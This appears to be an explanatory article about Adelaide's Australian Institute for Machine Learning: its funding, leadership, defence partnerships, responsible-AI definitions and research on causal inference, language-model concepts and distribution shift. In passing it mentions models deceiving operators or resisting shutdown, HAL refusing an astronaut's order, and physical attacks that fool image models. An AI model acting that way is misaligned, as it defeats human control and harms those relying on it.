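# The Australian Institute for Machine Learning in Adelaide and responsible AI

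## How the institute began, who runs it and who pays for it

The Australian Institute for Machine Learning (AIML) is a research institute of Adelaide University in South Australia. It began in 2018 and now has more than 200 researchers, engineers and students. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns to do a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. AIML grew out of computer vision, the part of AI that extracts information from images and video, such as where a pedestrian is or whether two cameras have filmed the same person. Since December 2024 the institute has also hosted the Responsible AI Research Centre (RAIR Centre), a joint venture with CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

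Governments, the university and companies pay for AIML, mostly through programmes with a fixed sum and a stated purpose.

### From vision group to institute

Before 2018 the University of Adelaide had a computer vision group called the Australian Centre for Visual Technologies (ACVT). When the state announced the new institute, OpenGov Asia reported that the group's work included detecting pedestrians for driverless cars and turning flat images into 3D ones. The group also worked on re-identification, which lets a video surveillance system recognise something it has already tracked, and on classifying overhead images for defence and farming.

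The South Australian Government provided A$7.1 million to turn this group into an institute and reserved A$1.5 million of it for defence research. In return, the institute had to do at least 18,000 hours of research for the state over five years, on projects to make government more productive and improve its services. That is 3,600 hours a year, or roughly two people working full time.

The state's other aims were economic. It wanted AIML to train South Australian workers in AI, help government agencies adopt it cheaply and help local businesses build products with it. None of the objectives that OpenGov Asia listed concerns the safety or trustworthiness of AI. A large programme devoted mainly to those concerns began only in 2024.

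The state also provided the premises. AIML became the lead tenant of a new innovation incubator on the site of the old Royal Adelaide Hospital, a precinct now called Lot Fourteen, and is still based there.

Lockheed Martin Australia, the local subsidiary of the American defence company, was the institute's first "Foundation Partner". According to the University of Adelaide's *Lockheed Martin partners with Uni of Adelaide on machine learning* (2018), the company agreed to move a team from its Melbourne research laboratory to work beside AIML's researchers, and to support students from honours level up to postdoctoral work. The agreement ran for an initial three years and covered national security, such as automated information processing and decision support, and algorithms for air, sea, land, cyber and space systems. The university did not say how much the company was paying.

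The Australian Institute for Machine Learning's *2023–2025 Research Outcomes and Impact* still lists the defence company Lockheed Martin Australia as a partner, and in 2025 three AIML researchers won federal funding for PhD projects with the company. The same report describes a maritime defence planning tool that an AIML lecturer developed with Saab Australia. It also lists an A$330,000 project for the Asian Office of Aerospace Research and Development, an arm of the US Air Force's research office, on physical attacks that cause errors in models that analyse satellite images.

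### Directors, and a new university

Anton van den Hengel was the founding director of the Australian Institute for Machine Learning (AIML). The institute's *AIML members* page now lists him as chief scientist. He has also led the Centre for Augmented Reasoning, the first of the big funding programmes described below.

Simon Lucey became director in 2020. He had worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, the self-driving car company Argo AI and CSIRO, according to a speaker biography in *Why Foundational AI Matters!* (2025), from the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE). He stepped down on 7 September 2026 to lead a new AI venture. Adelaide University's *AIML Director steps down, moves into new venture* (2026) promised an international search for a successor but did not name the venture or an interim director. Lucey keeps a part-time professorship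 so he can continue supervising his current students and administering his existing grants. Mark Hutchinson, the university's pro vice-chancellor for research performance, called the move a successful translation of research into a company that also retains Lucey's talent. That description is generous, given that the institute lost its director, but the part-time post partly supports it.

Dynamic Business' *Startup Radar* reported on 1 November 2026 that van den Hengel had also founded a company, Metacognition, earlier that year with Paul Dalby and another professor, Stephen Gould. The Adelaide company builds software meant to make robots and AI agents reliable enough for tasks with real consequences, and it has raised $15 million. Dynamic Business does not name Lucey among the founders.

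The vacancy for director of AIML affects other posts too. Adelaide University's staff profile *Prof Simon Lucey*, last updated in April 2026, also lists him as director of the institute's research centre with the Commonwealth Bank, a post the September announcement does not mention. The university has also been recruiting a director for the RAIR Centre, with applications due by 9 November 2026. According to the recruitment firm Perrett Laver's advertisement, *Director, Responsible AI Research Centre (RAIR)*, that person will report to the director of AIML, so candidates were applying without knowing who their long-term boss would be.

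All this happened in the first year of Adelaide University, which replaced AIML's former parent, the University of Adelaide, in January 2026 after a merger with the University of South Australia. AIML now belongs to the new university's research and innovation division, which manages research across the university, while Lucey's remaining professorship is in the School of Computer Science and Information Technology. When the state gave AIML A$6 million in 2024, before the merger, one stated aim was to put the future university at the front of AI research in Australia.

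### The money, programme by programme

The Centre for Augmented Reasoning came first, with A$20 million from the federal Department of Education over four years from 2020. "Augmented reasoning" here means combining machine learning's pattern recognition with an ability to reason. Defence SA's *Next generation AI centre opens at Lot Fourteen* gave as examples robots that understand and follow people's instructions, and machines that keep learning as they interact with their surroundings. Much of the money went to researchers and students. The Australian Institute for Machine Learning says the centre has supported 36 postdoctoral researchers and 12 PhD students, and that its members have won 22 further grants worth more than A$35 million in total. The centre also paid for a 13-week programme to help research teams start companies, and its director helped set up the Kingston AI Group, a policy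 group of AI professors.

The institute says the centre's members have contributed to more than 2,000 publications since 2020, but the whole of AIML produces only about 300 a year, or some 1,500 over five years. The larger figure presumably includes papers that members wrote with other groups, or counts some papers more than once.

The centre held what the institute called a "Legacy Event" in May 2025, which suggests that the federal money had run out. Three other programmes had started in 2024.

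The state and the university fund the A$12 million Industrial AI program, which pays for research appointments and scholarships and helps small and medium-sized South Australian businesses adopt AI. The businesses receive grants of time with AIML's machine learning engineers, who build something for them, rather than cash. The institute often cites its work with Cropify, a small firm that grades grain and pulses. AIML engineers helped Cropify develop a prototype that assesses a standard sample of lentils from images in about 90 seconds, compared with 24 minutes for the manual process. The institute does not give an error rate for the prototype.

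The A$6 million that Premier Peter Malinauskas announced in May 2024 is almost certainly the state's half of this program, although the institute's report doesn't quite say so. The report lists the grant as "AIML 2.0", to be spent over four years and matched by the university. That makes A$12 million, from the same two payers and in the same year as the program. The purpose also fits, since in December 2024 the South Australian Government described the earlier A$6 million as building on AIML's success in helping businesses to develop AI products and improve productivity.

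The Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CommBank) is paying A$6 million over five years for the CommBank Centre for Foundational AI Research, which opened in September 2024. "Foundational AI" means the mathematics and algorithms underneath AI systems. According to Times Higher Education's *The AI innovators helping Australian companies get ahead*, the bank is interested in this research because a bank needs fast, accurate models that keep customers' data secure, so it cannot rely on standard open ones. In his 2025 lecture for ATSE, Lucey made a wider argument for the subject, presenting methods that need less data and power as a cost-effective way for Australia to take a leading role in AI.

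The institute calls the bank's A$6 million over five years the largest corporate investment in AI in Australian history. That is hard to believe as worded, because A$1.2 million a year would pay for only a handful of senior engineers, and a large company can easily spend more on its own AI systems. The claim may hold for corporate funding of university AI research. The institute also cites a news report that the investment had paid for itself within three weeks, but does not give the calculation behind it.

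The RAIR Centre is the largest of the three, at A$20 million. Its aim is AI that people can trust with real decisions. InDaily's *Australian research centre launched to tackle responsible AI* (2024) reported that half of the money comes from the university, with A$5 million each from CSIRO and the state. The government called this an "initial" investment and did not say how many years it covers.

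Put together, the 2024 commitments look like this, in millions of Australian dollars and counting the May 2024 grant as part of the Industrial AI program:

| Programme | State | University | CSIRO | Commonwealth Bank | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial AI program | 6 | 6 | – | – | 12 |
| CommBank Centre | – | – | – | 6 | 6 |
| RAIR Centre | 5 | 10 | 5 | – | 20 |
| **Total** | **11** | **16** | **5** | **6** | **38** |

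The institute's own report gives two other totals for the same three programmes: "over $40M" in the director's overview and "more than $33 million" in the list of grants. It doesn't break down either total. Leaving out one of the A$5 million contributions to the RAIR Centre would give exactly A$33 million, but this is only a guess at the reason, and the $40 million figure has no obvious explanation.

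The university itself is the biggest contributor, at 42 per cent of the total. Only A$22 million came from outside, and A$16 million of that was public money from the state and CSIRO. None of the three announcements separates the new cash in the university's share from staff time or space that it would have paid for anyway. Federal money for the large programmes has shrunk, from A$20 million from the Department of Education in 2020 to A$5 million through CSIRO in 2024.

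AIML also receives individual grants. The report lists a selection from 2023 to 2025, and those with a stated value total about A$12 million. AIML does not get all of that, because several grants went to larger teams that include AIML members. AIML shares the largest grant, A$3.8 million for AI-assisted lung imaging, with the University of Melbourne and the company 4DMedical. That money comes from a federal commercialisation scheme. A federal health grant of A$2 million went to a project that aims to diagnose endometriosis earlier. The grains industry provided A$1.93 million for machine learning research and engineering.

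According to Lucey's 2025 speaker biography, AIML secured more than A$100 million during his directorship. The four big programmes total A$58 million, or about A$70 million with the listed grants. The remaining A$30 million or so may well be grants from before 2023 and smaller contracts, but the public figures are too incomplete to check this.

### Size and output

Adelaide University calls AIML the country's largest university-based machine learning research institute. The recruitment advertisement for the RAIR Centre's director calls it the largest university-based research group in computer vision and machine learning. Neither source supports its claim with a comparison to other groups. AIML's more than 200 members include students, so the paid staff is smaller.

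The Australian Institute for Machine Learning reports 278 papers for 2023 and 302 publications for 2024, but had counted 109 for 2025 by September. It does not explain the drop, which may reflect timing, since some of the field's big conferences fall late in the year.

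## What the institute means by responsible AI

AIML's definition of responsible AI, given on the Responsible AI Research Centre's website, is developing and using AI in ways that benefit individuals, groups and society as a whole while "minimising the risk of negative consequences". The wording is older than the centre. Jon Whittle, then director of CSIRO's digital arm, Data61, used the same sentence in *Responsible AI* (2023), a collection of 13 short essays from ATSE and AIML, and credited it to a book he was writing with colleagues. The federal government's definition of "safe and responsible AI", in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The 10 guardrails*, is almost identical.

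"Minimising" the risk from an AI system has to mean something like reducing it as far as is practical while keeping the benefit, because literally minimising it would mean not building the system. Someone then has to judge how much risk a given benefit is worth, and the definition doesn't specify who.

The centre also cites the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which sets voluntary technical standards. ISO describes responsible AI as an effort to align AI with society's values and expectations, including on bias, transparency and privacy. It says AI should serve everyone's interests, whatever their gender, race, faith, location or wealth. This description is more demanding about who should benefit, but it doesn't settle which values count. ISO's overview of ethical concerns about AI, ISO/IEC (2022), is explicitly not meant to advocate any specific set of values.

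The RAIR Centre says that developers must "hard-wire" values and ethics into AI from the start. It also accepts that there is no agreed list of principles, which makes it difficult to know which ones to build in. It points to ten guardrails from the federal government as something more definite.

### The ten guardrails, and what replaced them

The government issued the guardrails on 5 September 2024, in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024). They apply to organisations that supply or use AI, and they have more to do with management than with algorithms. An organisation that adopts them agrees to:

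1. make someone accountable for its use of AI, with a strategy and staff training
2. assess and manage risks for as long as a system is in use
3. protect systems from cyberattack and keep track of where data came from and how good it is
4. test systems before deployment and monitor them afterwards
5. make sure people can control a system or intervene
6. tell people when AI is making decisions, interacting with them or generating content
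7. give affected people a way to challenge how it uses AI and what results
8. share information about data and models with other organisations in the supply chain
9. keep records that let outsiders check compliance
10. consult the people affected, with attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness.

None of this creates a legal duty. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources tells organisations not to let the benefits of AI distract them from possible harms, and says leaders cannot outsource their accountability. But each organisation decides which risks are acceptable, based on the likely harm to users and a tolerance for risk that it sets itself. A company with a high tolerance could follow the whole procedure honestly and still deploy something most people would reject.

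The guardrails are also out of date. In October 2025 the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) reduced them to six practices: decide who is accountable, understand impacts, manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. The centre, part of the industry department, said it had removed redundant language and widened the audience to include developers. Record-keeping and the ability to challenge a decision no longer have their own headings.

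The Department of Industry, Science and Resources now labels the 2024 standard "no longer in use" and refers readers to the National AI Centre's *Essential AI practices*. The RAIR Centre's website still presents the ten guardrails as current. The page is probably just out of date, which is slightly embarrassing because a Data61 team helped write the replacement, according to CSIRO's *Collaboration with the National AI Centre (NAIC)*.

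### Where the authors of the 2023 collection differ

Most of the essays in the 2023 collection include the author's own definition of responsible AI. Whittle's adds a good deal to the RAIR Centre's one-sentence definition. He treats responsibility as a matter of degree. The work to reduce ChatGPT's biases is evidence of a responsible approach, he writes, while the remaining biases are evidence against it. He also counts harms outside the product, such as the environmental impact of running a large model and the use of low-paid workers in Africa to label violent and racist text so that ChatGPT could avoid producing it.

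Whittle also suggests that each organisation write its own definition for its setting, and asks whether that definition is "specific enough to be falsifiable". This seems the most useful idea in the collection, because it would give a project a standard it could fail, which the general definition is too loose to do.

The contributors disagree most about what people should do when a machine is making decisions. Ian Oppermann, then the New South Wales government's chief data scientist, wants a capable person with real authority to make any decision that matters, rather than rubber-stamp the machine's answer. Michael Milford, a roboticist at Queensland University of Technology, doubts that this can work for robots and driverless cars, because nobody can supervise them constantly and stepping in after an accident is too late. He wants systems that can detect when their own conclusions are unreliable.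 In his example, a car's positioning system suddenly places it on a street across the city. A car that could detect that the jump was impossible would brake safely or alert a remote operator.

Even where supervision is possible, Oppermann's solution of putting a person in charge doesn't guarantee a better decision. Carolyn Semmler and Lana Tikhomirov, who study human decision-making at the University of Adelaide, point out that doctors sometimes follow an AI system's advice against good clinical practice, and sometimes ignore it when it would have helped. Semmler and Tikhomirov want designers to start with how experts such as radiologists work, then find where a tool would help.

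Another dispute is about explanation. Kylie Walker, ATSE's chief executive, wants people to be able to broadly understand how AI systems work. Oppermann thinks that modern neural networks are too large for anyone to trace how they reached an answer, and that any explanation would be "largely meaningless". These positions are compatible if Walker means a general grasp of the technology, but someone who has just lost a job or a loan because of a model will usually want to know the reason in their own case. (Oppermann wrote his definition of responsible AI with ChatGPT's help, and said so.)

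Andrew Dettmer, national president of the Australian Manufacturing Workers Union, asks for much more than the other essayists. He wants people to have the right to withdraw from any AI system and to refuse the collection of their data at work. He points out that Australian workers' main right to consultation about new technology dates from a 1984 case. He calls for a "social licence", meaning that people under the control of AI should have a say in it and some recourse. In their joint summary of the essays, ATSE and AIML kept the phrase but tied it to data inputs, fail-safe mechanisms and verifiable security, which are worthwhile but which engineers can provide without consulting workers.

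Mary-Anne Williams, an AI researcher at UNSW Business School, argues that Australia must develop its own AI technology, not just work on "safe and responsible" AI and adapt technology from other countries. Simon Lucey, then AIML's director, held a similar view. His essay treats responsible AI partly as an economic opportunity for whichever country gets ahead in it. At the launch of the RAIR Centre a year later, CSIRO (2024) quoted him as saying, "Safeguards alone are not enough; we also need innovation."

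### Four research themes

The Responsible AI Research Centre's *Team* page lists four research themes, each with one leader from AIML and one from CSIRO.

| Theme now | Name at launch | AIML leader | CSIRO leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tackling misinformation | Same | Simon Lucey | Surya Nepal |
| Safe AI in the real world | Same | Qi Wu | Jiajun Liu |
| AI system evaluation for safety | Diverse AI | Dino Sejdinovic | Qinghua Lu |
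| Causal AI for a changing world | AI that can explain its actions | Javen Qinfeng Shi | Lina Yao |

AIML contributes machine learning research, and CSIRO contributes software engineering for AI, which covers how developers build, test and monitor the whole system around a model. This division is clearest in the evaluation theme, which pairs Sejdinovic, who works on statistical methods for trustworthy machine learning, with Lu, who runs Data61's software engineering team for AI.

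The misinformation theme began with methods for attributing AI-generated content to trusted sources and now also covers detecting fakes. The real-world theme covers robots and other systems that must navigate and handle objects without hurting anyone.

"Diverse AI" was always an odd name for the theme. At the launch, CSIRO described it as developing systems that can assess the limits of their own knowledge and express uncertainty reliably, which has no obvious connection with diversity. That description is much closer to what Milford had asked for, and the new name fits it better. According to the Responsible AI Research Centre's *Themes* page, the work now also covers flaws in reasoning, and a system that lacks information should ask for more data or for human help instead of guessing.

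The change from "AI that can explain its actions" to causal AI matters more. Even at the launch, the description under the old name was about systems that understand cause and effect rather than about explanation. A model might correctly predict what a new fertiliser will do to a crop without showing a farmer how it reached that prediction. In its current description, the centre promises systems that adapt to new situations and predict the consequences of interventions, but not that they will explain themselves. The centre has therefore made its label more accurate and dropped a goal that many people would expect of responsible AI.

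The centre's research fellows do more varied work than the themes suggest. Arpit Garg works on tracing where AI-generated content came from, and Boming Xia on evaluating AI agents throughout their use. Both topics clearly fit the themes. Xinyu Li applies causal methods to materials and drug discovery. Jinan Zou's research includes agriculture, but he also leads a team building an automated trading platform for shares and digital currencies. The centre's definition of a benefit is broad enough that it could include more reliable trading software, and probably almost any other profitable product.

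### Ethics, safety and alignment

People often use "responsible AI" interchangeably with three other terms, and the differences help to show what the centre does and doesn't study.

AI ethics is about which uses of AI are right and whose interests should count. Australia has eight official AI Ethics Principles, including fairness, privacy and accountability. Responsible AI covers what an organisation does to act on principles like these. The government's guardrails are an example, since the department matched them to the principles one by one.

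AI safety, in its narrower sense, means preventing severe accidents and misuse, such as a robot injuring someone or a criminal using a model to plan an attack. Alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intended. The RAIR Centre also talks about "aligning" AI, but with society's values rather than its designers' goals. A program that rejects older job applicants because its owner wants it to is aligned in the technical sense, but most people would call it irresponsible. Dettmer's essay includes a fictional example of the technical problem. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, refuses an astronaut's order to let him back into the ship.

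The centre's programme covers part of AI safety. The real-world theme deals with physical accidents, the evaluation theme with overconfident answers, and the misinformation theme with one kind of misuse. None of the four themes addresses whether a model could help someone make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. They also don't include alignment in the technical sense, such as whether a capable model might deceive its operators or resist a shutdown. The centre names fairness and privacy among its concerns, but neither has its own theme.

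Some of its people do work on these subjects elsewhere. Liming Zhu, who leads Data61, represents Australia in the international scientific report on AI safety. Lu contributes to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the largest AI developers set up. Jason Xue leads AI security research at Data61. A centre with A$20 million can't study everything, and robots and uncertainty suit AIML's background in computer vision. But the centre's stated aim is to put Australia at the global forefront of "safe and responsible" AI, and it leaves out large parts of the safety field.

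### Who runs the centre

The centre has had trouble settling on a director. At the launch in December 2024, South Australia's Department of State Development identified Lucey as interim director and expected the centre to be fully operational by early 2025 (*Groundbreaking research centre launched to support safe adoption of AI tech*). The university then advertised the permanent job, with applications due by 20 October 2025 (Lot Fourteen, *Responsible AI Research (RAIR) Centre Director*). The centre's website later listed Shi, who founded AIML's causal AI group, as director.

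The university advertised the position again in 2026. Perrett Laver described a two-year fixed term combined with a professorship and called the position "newly created", as the 2025 advertisement had. That suggests Shi was filling in during the search, but the university hasn't said so. The job requires setting the direction of a research centre and building a personal research group, and two years is a short time to do both.

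Shi and Lucey are on the centre's leadership team with Zhu and Nepal of CSIRO, Laura Parry of the university, and Andrew Dunbar, whose job is to support the state's innovation system. All six come from the three organisations that fund the centre. The team has no separate seat for a union, a consumer group or anyone else who might speak for people affected by AI.

Outsiders could take part in December 2025, when the centre, CSIRO and the state government held the Next Generation Responsible AI Symposium in Adelaide. The organisers planned for more than 200 researchers, senior officials and industry partners. The Australian Institute for Machine Learning said that the symposium and an imaging conference it organised around the same time also let members of the public help shape Australian AI. The centre runs workshops and talks for the wider community, mainly to teach people about AI.

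### Trying the definition on two defence projects

AIML's defence work is a good test of the definition, because the benefits and harms can fall on different people. One example is the maritime planning tool that Tim Chen developed with Saab Australia. According to AIML, it supports real-time decisions under "fog of war" pressure and helps crews train and rehearse missions. The title of the project's case study refers to defence against hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The case study comes from Defence Trailblazer, a programme with federal education funding that joins two universities with more than 210 companies. The programme's *Concept to Sovereign Capability* lists defensive hypersonics as one of six priority research areas.

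The tool easily meets the RAIR Centre's main definition, since it could protect sailors' lives and its developers can reduce the risks by testing it. The ISO description is harder to meet. If AI has to serve everyone's interests regardless of location, a tool meant to give one navy "decision superiority" over another probably fails, unless one argues that stronger defences deter war and so benefit both sides. Dettmer's right to withdraw, taken literally, would rule the tool out, since a sailor can't opt out of a plan just because software helped make it.

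The guardrail on human control raises a more practical problem. The decision support tool leaves the decision to an officer, which is a real safeguard when officers are planning or rehearsing and have time to question its suggestions. But with a hypersonic missile on the way, they may have only moments to decide and could end up as the rubber stamp that Oppermann warned about. AIML's short account doesn't include how often the tool gives bad advice or how officers respond when it does, and both are needed to judge the tool properly.

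The other project is the US Air Force-funded study of physical attacks on satellite image models. In a physical attack, someone changes a real object rather than the image file. They might paint a pattern on a truck so that a model no longer recognises it from above. Research like this is a normal part of AI security, because people can't fix weaknesses they don't know about. The guardrails on cyber protection and testing both depend on someone looking for such flaws.

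The same results could also help an army hide its trucks or the US Air Force fool somebody else's model. Whether the study does more good than harm depends on what the researchers publish and who uses it first. A general promise to minimise risk gives them little help with either.

So the definition permits both projects. It seems to clearly forbid only work that benefits no one or work whose developers ignored an easy way to make it safer, so its effect depends largely on who applies it. In 2023 Oppermann described a stricter arrangement in New South Wales, where an expert committee reviewed government AI projects that cost more than A$5 million or crossed certain risk thresholds. The federal guardrails leave the assessment to the organisation developing the project, so under them AIML and Saab would judge their own tool.

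## What its research shows about when a model can be trusted

Anyone judging a tool like the one AIML developed with Saab has to know when its answers are reliable, and a high score on past data isn't enough to show that. A model can learn a pattern that stops holding once people act on its predictions, or one that holds only where the training data came from. In a hospital, an accurate model can still do little to help some patients. AIML researchers have worked on all of these problems.

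Only some of this work belongs to the RAIR Centre. The centre's publications page, on Adelaide University's website, points readers to its theme leaders' Google Scholar profiles instead of listing papers, so readers have to check each paper's acknowledgements to see whether the centre helped fund it. The language model study described below acknowledges the centre. The study of distribution shift is older than the centre, and the project on testing hospital AI credits the Centre for Augmented Reasoning.

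### Prediction and intervention

Causal AI, the specialty of Javen Qinfeng Shi's group, depends on a distinction between two probabilities. P(Y|X) is the probability of an outcome Y among the cases where X happens to be true. P(Y|do(X)) is the probability of Y if someone makes X true in every case. Making X true can lower the probability of Y even when Y is more common among the cases where X happens to be true.

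In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill. Its doctors treat 80 per cent of the severe cases and 20 per cent of the mild ones.

| Patients | Treated | Of these, recovered | Untreated | Of these, recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| **All** | **500** | **290 (58%)** | **500** | **360 (72%)** |

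The treatment improves the chance of recovery by ten percentage points for both kinds of patient. Yet only 58 per cent of treated patients recover overall, compared with 72 per cent of untreated patients, because doctors gave the treatment mostly to people who were already less likely to recover.

To find P(recovery|do(treatment)), take the recovery rate of treated patients at each level of severity and weight it by how common that level is among all patients, not just among the treated:

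P(Y|do(X)) = Σ P(Y|X, z) P(z), where z is severity.

If doctors treated every patient, 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70% would recover. If they treated none, 60% would recover. Under their present habits, 65% of patients recover.

A model trained only on treatment and outcome would correctly predict a 58 per cent chance of recovery for treated patients at this hospital. If managers stopped treating people because of this prediction, recovery would fall from 65 to 60 per cent. If they treated everyone instead, the model would still predict 58 per cent, but 70 per cent would recover. Testing the model on old records would not reveal either mistake.

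The calculation only works if the hospital recorded severity and nothing else affects both treatment and recovery. Suppose doctors also avoided treating frail patients, and nobody recorded who was frail. The 70 per cent figure would then be wrong, and more records of the same kind wouldn't fix it. A randomised trial would fix it because chance would decide who got the treatment.

The Australian Institute for Machine Learning reports that Shi's group won the Open Catalyst Challenge in 2023 with a success rate of 46 per cent. Meta's AI researchers ran the contest, which was about using machine learning to speed up the search for new catalysts. The institute doesn't explain how much the group's causal methods contributed. A chemist would still have to check the results, since the winning method failed more than half the time.

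### Concepts inside a language model

The group's work for the RAIR Centre includes a more theoretical question. A large language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Nobody explicitly teaches it concepts such as sentiment or French, but researchers keep finding that its internal numbers line up with them. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation. Six of the nine authors, including Shi and van den Hengel, list AIML as an affiliation, and the RAIR Centre partly funded five of those six.

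Their starting point is a simplified account of where text comes from. Hidden concepts, c, produce both the text so far, x, and the next token, y:

p(x, y) = Σ p(x|c) p(y|c) p(c), summed over every combination of concepts.

The concepts can influence one another in any causal pattern without loops. The authors then compare this account with the formula that a language model uses to predict the next token, and show that under certain conditions

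f(x) ≈ A · log p(c|x) + b.

Here f(x) is the list of numbers that the model computes from the text just before it picks a token. The term log p(c|x) lists the log-probability of each combination of concepts given that text. A is a fixed table of weights that mixes those log-probabilities, and b is a constant.

If a text looks more French, the probability of "French" goes up and the model's internal numbers move in a roughly fixed direction, whatever the text is about. This would explain why a simple linear classifier, or "probe", can detect the language from those numbers. It would also explain why engineers can push a model from one concept towards another by adding a fixed set of numbers to them, and why the difference between "man" and "woman" inside a model resembles the difference between "king" and "queen".

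The result depends on several assumptions:

- Training went perfectly, so the model's predictions match the true frequencies in the data.
- Concepts come in separate categories, and for someone who knew all of them, the earlier text would add nothing about the next token.
- The tokens are varied enough in the model's final layer, which is almost always true.
- The text and the next token together nearly determine the concepts.
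- Swapping one token for another changes the probabilities of the concepts only slightly.

Liu and colleagues describe the conditions as mild. Perfect training is a standard idealisation in this kind of theory, but the assumption that earlier text adds nothing beyond its concepts is harder to accept. The next word in a novel may be an unusual surname from three pages back, so the concepts would have to be fine enough to include that surname, and concepts that specific aren't much like the ideas people have in mind. The last condition is also awkward because the weights in A come from the differences between tokens that it requires to be small, so it is unclear how much information about concepts survives.

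Even if every condition holds, the formula doesn't let anyone work out all the probabilities. Twenty-seven yes-or-no concepts have more than 134 million combinations, but the models in the study represent a text with a few thousand numbers at most, so many different sets of probabilities could give the same numbers.

The researchers tested the theory on artificial data, where they knew the true concepts. As the theory predicts, linear classifiers recovered the concepts more accurately with more observed variables, because more observations leave less doubt about what produced them.

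Real text doesn't come labelled with the concepts behind it, so for real models they used 27 pairs of texts, with the two texts in each pair differing in a single concept. For each pair, they calculated the direction between the model's internal representations of the two texts and trained a classifier to tell them apart. In the Llama and Pythia model families and in DeepSeek-R1, each classifier lined up with its own concept's direction and much less with the other 26. This fits the theory but is fairly weak support for it, because a classifier trained on a pair will line up with the difference between its two members, and unrelated directions tend to be nearly perpendicular anyway when there are thousands of dimensions.

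Liu and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a model's internal numbers into separate features that people can understand. They trained four kinds on small Pythia models and looked for the feature that best matched each of the 27 concepts. The average correlation was below 0.8 for all four, where 1 would be a perfect match. Their own design, which also encourages features to share structure, did best. Someone using these tools to check, for example, whether a dangerous concept is active in a model should therefore expect imprecise readings.

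The theorem also doesn't show that language models understand causes, because it concerns p(c|x), the ordinary probability of a concept given the text, not the "do" kind. A model could represent "severe illness" and "treatment" perfectly and still produce the wrong answer for the invented hospital, that treatment is bad for people.

### Familiar and unfamiliar data

A model also has to work in places its training data doesn't cover. Developers usually train several versions of a model, test them on other data from the same source as the training data, and keep the one with the highest score. This makes sense if the version that does best on familiar data also does best elsewhere. Several large studies had found that it usually does. In one of them, Florian Wenzel and colleagues advised people who want a robust model to focus on its accuracy on familiar data.

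*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can be bad advice. ID and OOD stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution, meaning familiar and shifted data. Only one of the four authors, Ehsan Abbasnejad, was at Adelaide, and Damien Teney was at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland. But AIML contributed a little more than this suggests, because the training method that made the pattern obvious came from an earlier paper by Teney, Abbasnejad, Lucey and van den Hengel.

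The problem comes from features that predict the answer in one place and mislead in another. For example, the hospitals in a training set might happen to stain most of their tumour slides a slightly darker purple. A model that uses only the shape of the cells might be right 88 per cent of the time at any hospital. One that also uses the colour might be right 95 per cent of the time at those hospitals but 70 per cent at a new one with different stains. The second model would score higher on the usual test. Teney and colleagues prove a simple version of this for linear models, showing that if the misleading feature changes enough between settings, adding it reduces the error on familiar data and increases it on shifted data.

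Their main experiment used Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals in which a model has to detect tumours. They held back one hospital's images as the unfamiliar setting. They started with ten copies of an image network that differed only in the random numbers used in their original training. They froze everything except the last layer, then retrained that layer 100 times per network, using ten random starting points and ten training lengths. That gave 1,000 ordinary models. They repeated the process with a method that trains 24 versions at once and penalises them for relying on the same features, which produced another 24,000.

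In nearly all of the ten networks, the ordinary models that were more accurate at the familiar hospitals were less accurate at the new one, although the differences at the familiar hospitals were small. The trade-off was much clearer among the more varied models. Accuracy rose in both settings up to a point, but further gains at the familiar hospitals then came with losses at the new one. Developers who trained until accuracy peaked at the familiar hospitals would therefore have trained for too long.

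The team then tried five other datasets with standard training methods and found the inverse pattern, to different extents, in four of them. They also explained how others had missed it. The trade-off disappeared when they kept only the ordinary models trained for the longest time and put all ten networks on one chart. Studies that keep only models with top scores on familiar data have the same problem, because they discard the models that could have shown the trade-off.

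The trade-off doesn't always hold. Teney and colleagues say it's difficult to estimate how common it is, and the best methods on Camelyon17 beat all of their models in both settings by building in extra knowledge about the task. In work that came out after the paper's first version, Hiroki Naganuma and colleagues tried a wider range of training settings than earlier studies had, and they also found more varied relationships than the steady upward line. Familiar accuracy is probably still a useful guide in many cases, but researchers can't use it to tell which cases are the exceptions.

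Collecting more data of the same kind may not help either. If darker slides indicate tumours at every hospital in the training set, a model trained on ten times as many slides from those hospitals will still learn to associate darkness with tumours. The authors recommend testing on data from several sources, which is sensible but only possible if the developer has such data. They admit that there's no reliable way to identify which models will do well on unfamiliar data.

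### Knowing when not to answer

Uncertainty estimation aims to make a model flag the cases where it's likely to be wrong, which is the next best thing to knowing in advance that it will work. Dino Sejdinovic and Qinghua Lu lead the part of the RAIR Centre's programme that includes this work.

A model's confidence is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that events it gives an 80 per cent chance happen about 80 per cent of the time. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 scans and gets 100 wrong. If it withholds its answer on the 200 scans where its confidence is lowest, and those include 60 of the mistakes, only 40 of the remaining 800 answers are wrong. The error rate falls from 10 per cent to 5, but doctors have to read the other 200 scans without help, and those are probably the hard ones.

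Some evidence from outside AIML suggests that withholding answers helps in practice. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) used a second model to hold back the first one's poor predictions, and found that this can improve the results people and AI achieve together. They were partly concerned that predictions may be less accurate for certain groups of patients. This also matters for the design, because a group that accounts for most of the withheld answers gets the least help from the system.

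Calibration has the same weakness as accuracy, though. The model in the invented hospital was perfectly calibrated when it gave treated patients a 58 per cent chance of recovery. Once the hospital treated everyone, that estimate would have been 12 points too low, and nothing in the model's output would have shown the change. Someone has to check the model's confidence where people will use it.

### From the model to the patient

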